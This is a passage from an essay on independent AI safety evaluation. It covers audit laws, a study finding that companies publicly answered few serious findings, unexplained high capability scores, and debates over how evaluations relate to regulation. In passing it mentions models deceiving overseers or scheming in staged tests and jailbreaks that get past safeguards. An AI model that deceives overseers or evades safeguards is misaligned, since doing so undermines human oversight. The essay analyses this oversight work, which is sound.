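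The embedded model has the strongest publication rules of these designs, at least on paper. The evaluators would write and release their own reports, whereas in New York the employer posts the summary and can quietly take it down. LegiScan's summary of the Illinois bill mentions rules for reporting, keeping and publishing audit results. A certificate can be the least informative format, since a company can display it without showing how narrowly the product passed. An assurance level would be useful even when most of the evidence has to stay secret, because readers would learn how closely the product had been examined, though not how often audits at that level miss a serious problem.

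None of the letter's five conditions requires evaluators to show that their earlier judgments were correct. New York's definition of an independent auditor doesn't require this either. It requires someone capable of objective and impartial judgment, but an impartial auditor could still be wrong most of the time. Having several evaluators helps a little, because disagreement reveals that at least one of them is mistaken, but they could all use the same poor test and agree on a wrong answer.

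A regulator could compare auditors before any catastrophe by giving each of them five models in which researchers had planted hidden faults. An auditor who catches 95% of such faults would find all five 77% of the time, while one who catches half would do so 3% of the time. A record of 20 real releases without a disaster would barely distinguish the two auditors. As with the mock crimes in polygraph research, a good score would not prove that an auditor could find a real danger, but a bad score would be a strong reason not to hire that auditor.

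### The case for starting with a weak duty

Regulators can reply that nobody could have written a strong audit requirement at the start. Auditing AI requires trained people, firms to employ them, contracts that protect trade secrets, and officials who can read the reports. A weak requirement creates demand for all of these, and lawmakers can tighten it later. It also exposes loopholes that they could not have found otherwise. Under Local Law 144, employers defined themselves out of the law's scope, and clients paid for audits and then hid them.

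This argument has some merit. *Null Compliance*, which is highly critical of the law, acknowledges that it created a market for algorithm auditors and a place to experiment with their techniques. In Gujarat, audit firms that had developed under a weak rule were ready to do accurate work once their incentives changed. Illinois has given developers and auditors about 18 months to prepare, which is a reasonable time to train people for work that hardly anyone has done.

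But Gujarat's weak rule produced unreliable reports for 13 years before anyone reformed it, and the reform followed a research project rather than gradual tightening. Audit firms that have built a business on an easy requirement may also oppose a harder one, and lawmakers will probably ask those firms for advice. People may assume that an audited risk has been dealt with, which reduces the pressure to improve the audit. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

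The defense of a weak audit requirement is more convincing when the requirement collects the information that a stronger one would need. A government could do this at little expense by requiring auditors to file every report in one public place, including the unfavorable ones, and to record their predictions so that others could later compare them with what happened. New York created no central collection of its audits, so the first people to count them had to search 391 employers' websites by hand.

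## What AI companies did with unfavorable findings

A public collection of audit reports would record what auditors found, but not whether anyone acted on it. A company's response to a bad result is some of the best evidence of why it wanted a test. After a good result, a company releases the model whether it wanted information or reassurance. After a bad result, a company that wanted information has a reason to delay the release or add safeguards, while one that wanted reassurance would rather play the result down or find another test.

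Many companies want safety tests both to find problems and to build trust. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside tests help validate safety claims and protect against blind spots, and that OpenAI also aims to "foster trust" in its own evaluations and safeguards. A bad result exposes a blind spot but may damage trust, so the company has to decide whether it cares more about finding problems or keeping trust. *Audit Cards* (2025) argues that audits work only if the tests are rigorous and the results are used in decisions.

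### Public responses to 179 serious findings

In November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues at Harvard published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Belfer Center paper that counts such responses. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

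The study classed a finding as adverse if it was an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer and described something that could be a credible safety hazard. It used the developers' own published safety frameworks to decide what counted as a hazard, which makes it harder for developers to dismiss the findings as someone else's worries. It then applied preset criteria for significant risk.

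For each finding that met those criteria, they looked for a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A mitigation counted only if the company had publicly documented it and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

| Category | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings | 211 |
| Adverse findings that met the significant-risk criteria | 179 |
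| Significant-risk findings with a specific, proportionate public response | 25 |
| Significant-risk findings without one | 154 |

The companies gave no adequate public response to 86% of the serious findings. A response counted as adequate only if it was both specific and proportionate, so some of the 154 findings may have received a vague reply or a small fix for a large problem.

Governments did little more than the companies. According to the study, policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), with binding action in only one of those cases.

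### Fixes that nobody announces

Companies may have acted on more than the 14% of serious findings that the study counted, because a company can fix a problem without telling anyone, or announce the fix without crediting the evaluator who found it. The 14% is the share of findings that companies acted on, multiplied by the share of those fixes that they publicly credited. If companies credited half of their fixes, they acted on 28% of the findings. If they credited one in five, they acted on 70%, and if they credited one in seven, they acted on nearly all of them.

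Companies seem to credit outside evaluators rarely. *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that system cards often mention them only in general terms, with little about their methods, and that by some analyses the quality of reporting has declined. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and finds that 68% were internal. A company may also have reasons to stay quiet, because publicly fixing a flaw means admitting that the earlier version had it, and describing it in detail could help attackers.

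Some fixes are also too general to match to one finding. OpenAI's Astra refused far more jailbreaks than its predecessor on the company's tests. That improvement may have addressed weaknesses that several outside teams had reported, but the study would count it only if OpenAI had linked it to their findings.

The study may also make companies look better than they are, because it could count only findings that evaluators published, and companies have some influence over publication. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, describes one such arrangement in *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Evaluators may publish after a company review and possible redactions, and the company also writes its own summary of their main findings. Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026) relays a report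 that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over publication because they worried about trade secrets.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that an exit clause in a review agreement may encourage a developer to take part, but also lets the developer keep adverse findings from the public, who would learn only that a review took place. By contrast, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided nonpublic information and let METR publish without their approval, although METR left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

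The study also covers only outsiders' findings. One of the costliest responses on record, Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from the public, followed the company's own testing. A company may take its own tests more seriously than outsiders' tests, perhaps because its staff understand the model better or find an outsider's criticism easier to dismiss.

The 86% figure therefore measures public accountability. It is weak evidence that companies want tests only for comfort, because a company that fixed a problem without announcing it used the test for information. But customers and regulators can't see unannounced fixes, and they have kept relying on developers' safety claims without evidence that developers act on most serious findings, as one would expect if a test's existence were enough to reassure them.

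Evaluators could find out more by repeating their tests on each company's next model. A weakness might disappear even if the company ignored the finding, since models improve for many reasons, so evaluators would also need a comparison group. They could create one by choosing some minor findings at random and reporting them to the company a few months late. If weaknesses disappeared sooner when evaluators reported them promptly, the reports were probably making a difference.

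### Oversight in older industries

The Belfer Center study also compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. It concludes that companies would respond more consistently if AI had similar formal mechanisms for giving inspectors access to systems, requiring companies to answer findings and correct problems, verifying the corrections, and checking later whether they had lasted.

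A duty to respond is useful even when an organization neglects it. When the Department of Homeland Security failed to answer its inspector general about the shoes-on policy, reporters could point to a missed deadline. AI companies usually have no deadline for replying to an academic paper about their models, so their silence is much harder to interpret.

Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* makes a similar comparison with medicine. Drug companies have to run clinical trials under rules set by the Food and Drug Administration, whereas the companies racing to sell AI models also decide whether those models are safe.

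The comparison is limited because food inspectors and factories already agree that salmonella is dangerous, while researchers still disagree about whether a model that deceives its overseers in a staged test would do so in real use. Legal powers are also not enough by themselves. Gujarat's pollution board could decertify auditors and close factories, but it still accepted false reports for 13 years.

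Companies could be required to respond to unfavorable findings without revealing trade secrets. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that both the company and an oversight body receive the full findings, including the confidential parts, so that the company is accountable for correcting problems. The public would get a shorter statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limitations. The company could then fix a dangerous flaw without publicizing it, and the oversight body would know whether it had done so.

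### High scores without an explanation

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published reports that used their own dangerous-capability evaluations to argue that new models were safe to release. The companies usually did not explain why the scores, some of them high, were compatible with safety, and they rarely specified what score would have changed their conclusion.

In its report on o3, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats but had not reached that point. Reaching it would have put them at the High level. The report gave results from four written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI thought the test was becoming too easy to be useful. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts.

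A low score can help rule out a danger if a dangerous model would have scored higher. But o3 already scored at or above the level of experts, so a more dangerous model could not have scored much higher. OpenAI must have based its conclusion on something else, such as a belief that success on written questions does not carry over to a laboratory. That belief would have been reasonable, and Active Site's laboratory trial gave it some support a few months later.

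OpenAI may therefore have been right about o3. But readers could not tell from its report whether the company had a good reason for its conclusion or would have released the model whatever the scores. OpenAI could have committed to treating a model as High if, for example, beginners with access to the model completed a certain laboratory task twice as often as beginners without it. Readers could then have debated the threshold and checked whether OpenAI kept to it.

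The other companies' reports had similar gaps. Google DeepMind described Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice biology tests without comparing them to human scores. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its "thresholds of concern" for biological weapons, but for most of the tests it did not explain what the thresholds meant or which ones mattered to the decision.

Even a clear threshold is of little use if the company runs the test in a way that understates the model's ability. Google DeepMind at first gave its model one attempt at each task in a test of AI research skills and reported a score of about 0.15. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, as a real user could make, it rose to about 0.72. The model would have exceeded a threshold of 0.5 only under the second method.

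The companies could have explained their reasoning at very little cost, so expense is not a good excuse for failing to do so. Immature science is a better one, because nobody knew how to estimate from a quiz score how many more people could make a pathogen. But a company could still have admitted that the test did not settle the matter. Developers may also not have wanted to commit to a number that their next model might exceed.

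Outside researchers have tried to set common standards for these reports. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three of that spring's most detailed reports with STREAM, a reporting framework for tests of chemical and biological risk. They note that publishing details of these tests can build public trust and let outsiders review the methods. But a long technical report may build trust among people who never read it, even if it omits the details a reviewer needs.

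### How far the reports improved

Developers have since answered part of this criticism by conceding that high scores may indicate danger. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry. The company therefore no longer had to explain how a model with such high scores could be below the threshold. In 2026, OpenAI rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, and Anthropic admitted that its quick biology tests could no longer support a strong argument that the risk was low.

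These responses are more candid than those in the 2025 reports. But a developer that concedes the danger also has to explain what test result would have led it to judge its safeguards inadequate. In one of OpenAI's tests, about one in 12 jailbreaks got past Astra's safeguards. That rate might be acceptable for requests that do little harm but far too high for requests that help someone attack a power grid.

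The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds and clear rules about who decides. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) examines how documents such as the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 turn measurements into claims about mitigations, release and remaining risk.

The 2025 criticism still matters most for models that a developer places just below a threshold, because that placement lets the developer avoid extra safeguards. OpenAI's deployment simulation avoids this problem for everyday misbehavior, since it forecasts a specific rate that can later be checked against real use. Claims about catastrophic abilities can't be checked so directly, so it is more important that companies commit in advance to what evidence would change their conclusions.

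### The case that evaluations crowd out laws

If companies can ignore or explain away unfavorable findings, people who worry about AI might do better to campaign for laws than to build more tests. The essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* goes further and argues that evaluations are harmful. Its author advises ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence.

Apollo Research published a plan for how its work would reduce risk, which assumed that regulations would require outside audits and action when an audit found something concerning. According to the essay, no such regulations exist, and its author knows of no case in which outside evaluations forced a company to block, delay or restrict a model. The essay also argues that evaluators take up money and talented people that campaigns for such laws could have used.

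The essay also accuses evaluators of reversing the burden of proof. It argues that companies should have to show that their research won't cause human extinction before they continue, but evaluators let them proceed until someone else shows that a particular model is dangerous. Companies also control evaluators' access to models, and according to the essay, insiders have admitted to avoiding public criticism for fear of losing that access.

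The author has an interest in the outcome, having ended the essay by suggesting that funders consider ControlAI, and doesn't estimate how much money or talent evaluations diverted. The claim of crowding out would need evidence that funders and staff would otherwise have worked on legislation, with some chance of success.

One reader replied with a list of existing laws, including the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and said that evaluators had often helped to get such laws passed. Another pointed out that the code of practice under the EU law calls for outside evaluations of the most serious risks. These examples counter the claim that there are no regulations, but most of these laws require companies to write plans, publish information or accept assessments. They do less to require companies to stop a release after a bad result.

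Other replies argued that tests and laws help each other. A law that depends on a test nobody has invented is hard to pass, while lawmakers can act more easily if competent evaluators already exist and the law only has to make companies cooperate with them. One reader compared the burden of proof in AI with that in medicine. Americans could once sell drugs without approval, and regulators gained strong powers only in stages. Earlier rules prepared the way for the government to greatly strengthen the FDA in 1962, after a public outcry over a drug disaster. On this view, AI evaluators are doing the groundwork that lets a government act quickly after a disaster.

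The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Alarming results from Mythos Preview helped persuade an administration that had opposed safety testing to ask for more of it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that tests merely distract from regulation. But the Belfer Center found only one binding action among 211 adverse findings, so the author's complaint that such findings rarely had consequences was mostly accurate.

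That count may miss some government action. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing" releases of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. If so, researchers would have trouble linking those decisions to any published finding. The nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a public records request for the government's secret framework for evaluating models. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the group received 132 pages, but describes the framework as only "very partly" revealed.

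### When a test makes people complacent

One reader who thought the essay overstated its case offered another argument against evaluations. A true statement that a certain model can't yet cause a certain catastrophe may still mislead someone who knows little about AI, because it may make them complacent about AI in general. They may later wish someone had pushed them to take the subject more seriously.

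This is close to the reassurance hypothesis, and it applies even to an accurate test. People can also mistake a preliminary test for a thorough one. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes METR's statement that nobody should think it audited GPT-4 or Claude, because its early work on them consisted of "informal pilots." METR had not claimed to provide meaningful oversight, but it felt the need to correct the record because of the confusion.

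Alarming results can also have unwanted effects. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, by a contributor to METR's tests, raises this concern about the group's well-known graph of the length of tasks that AI models can complete. It compares the graph to Moore's law, the forecast of steady progress in computer chips that became a target for chipmakers. If AI companies also invest to keep up with the curve, a graph meant to warn people about AI progress could speed up that progress.

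### What evaluators need from governments

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, wants to keep evaluations but thinks they depend on political support. *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht's essay from the time of OpenAI's o1 model, contrasts evaluations of severe risks with narrower assurance services, which companies buy for ordinary commercial reasons. Evaluations of severe risks have no natural market, so they need governments to fund them and attach consequences to the results, for example by making release conditional on them.

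Leicht expected evaluators to face four problems. Opponents would attack them for sharing funders with the policy groups that want to make evaluations compulsory. Frightening tests of capability would get more media attention than careful tests of propensity. People would interpret the same result in opposite ways, because a model that schemes after a suggestive prompt looks dangerous to those already worried and harmless to those who blame the prompt. Each time a company released a model despite an alarming result, people would get more used to ignoring such results.

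The prediction about funders was a good one. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to the effective altruism movement. The same funders paid for both evaluations and advocacy, which complicates the claim that evaluations crowd out advocacy. However, much of that advocacy was for evaluations rather than the kind of ban ControlAI wants.

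The prediction that people would learn to ignore alarming results is harder to assess. The low rate of public responses is consistent with it, but the government's reaction to Mythos Preview suggests that a result that is alarming enough can still get attention.

Leicht's most practical suggestion is that each evaluation should lead to a clear recommendation, ranging from not releasing the model to releasing it without limits. Evaluators, or a neutral body that combines their results, should also specify whether they are worried about the current model or about where the technology is heading. Otherwise, if a model with alarming results is released and does no harm, skeptics can say the evaluators were wrong, even if the evaluators were only worried about later models. Clear recommendations would let outsiders track how accurate the recommendations were and see more easily when a company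 had ignored one.

By 2026 Leicht thought the government needed to act faster than Congress could. In *Send Them In*, he calls on the White House to back outside evaluators, who would investigate incidents and work inside the major AI companies. If something went wrong, an official would phone the company and tell it to let the investigators in. Evaluators would have little authority of their own, but they could alert someone in government who had it. Leicht argues that companies have more power over evaluators when they can refuse them access, and that a government mandate would make it easier for evaluators to be critical.

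He concedes that government by phone call is "objectionable" and would prefer a law. This approach also leaves the consequences of a bad result to officials who may have their own reasons to want the model to pass. An administration that had praised a company's new model, or that feared a stock market crash, might never make the call.

Companies have started to give more evaluators access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on November 16 and presented them as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of a pledge that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. The assessors could return after a few months and publish what OpenAI had done about each of their findings,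 information that most of the reports in the Belfer Center study lacked.
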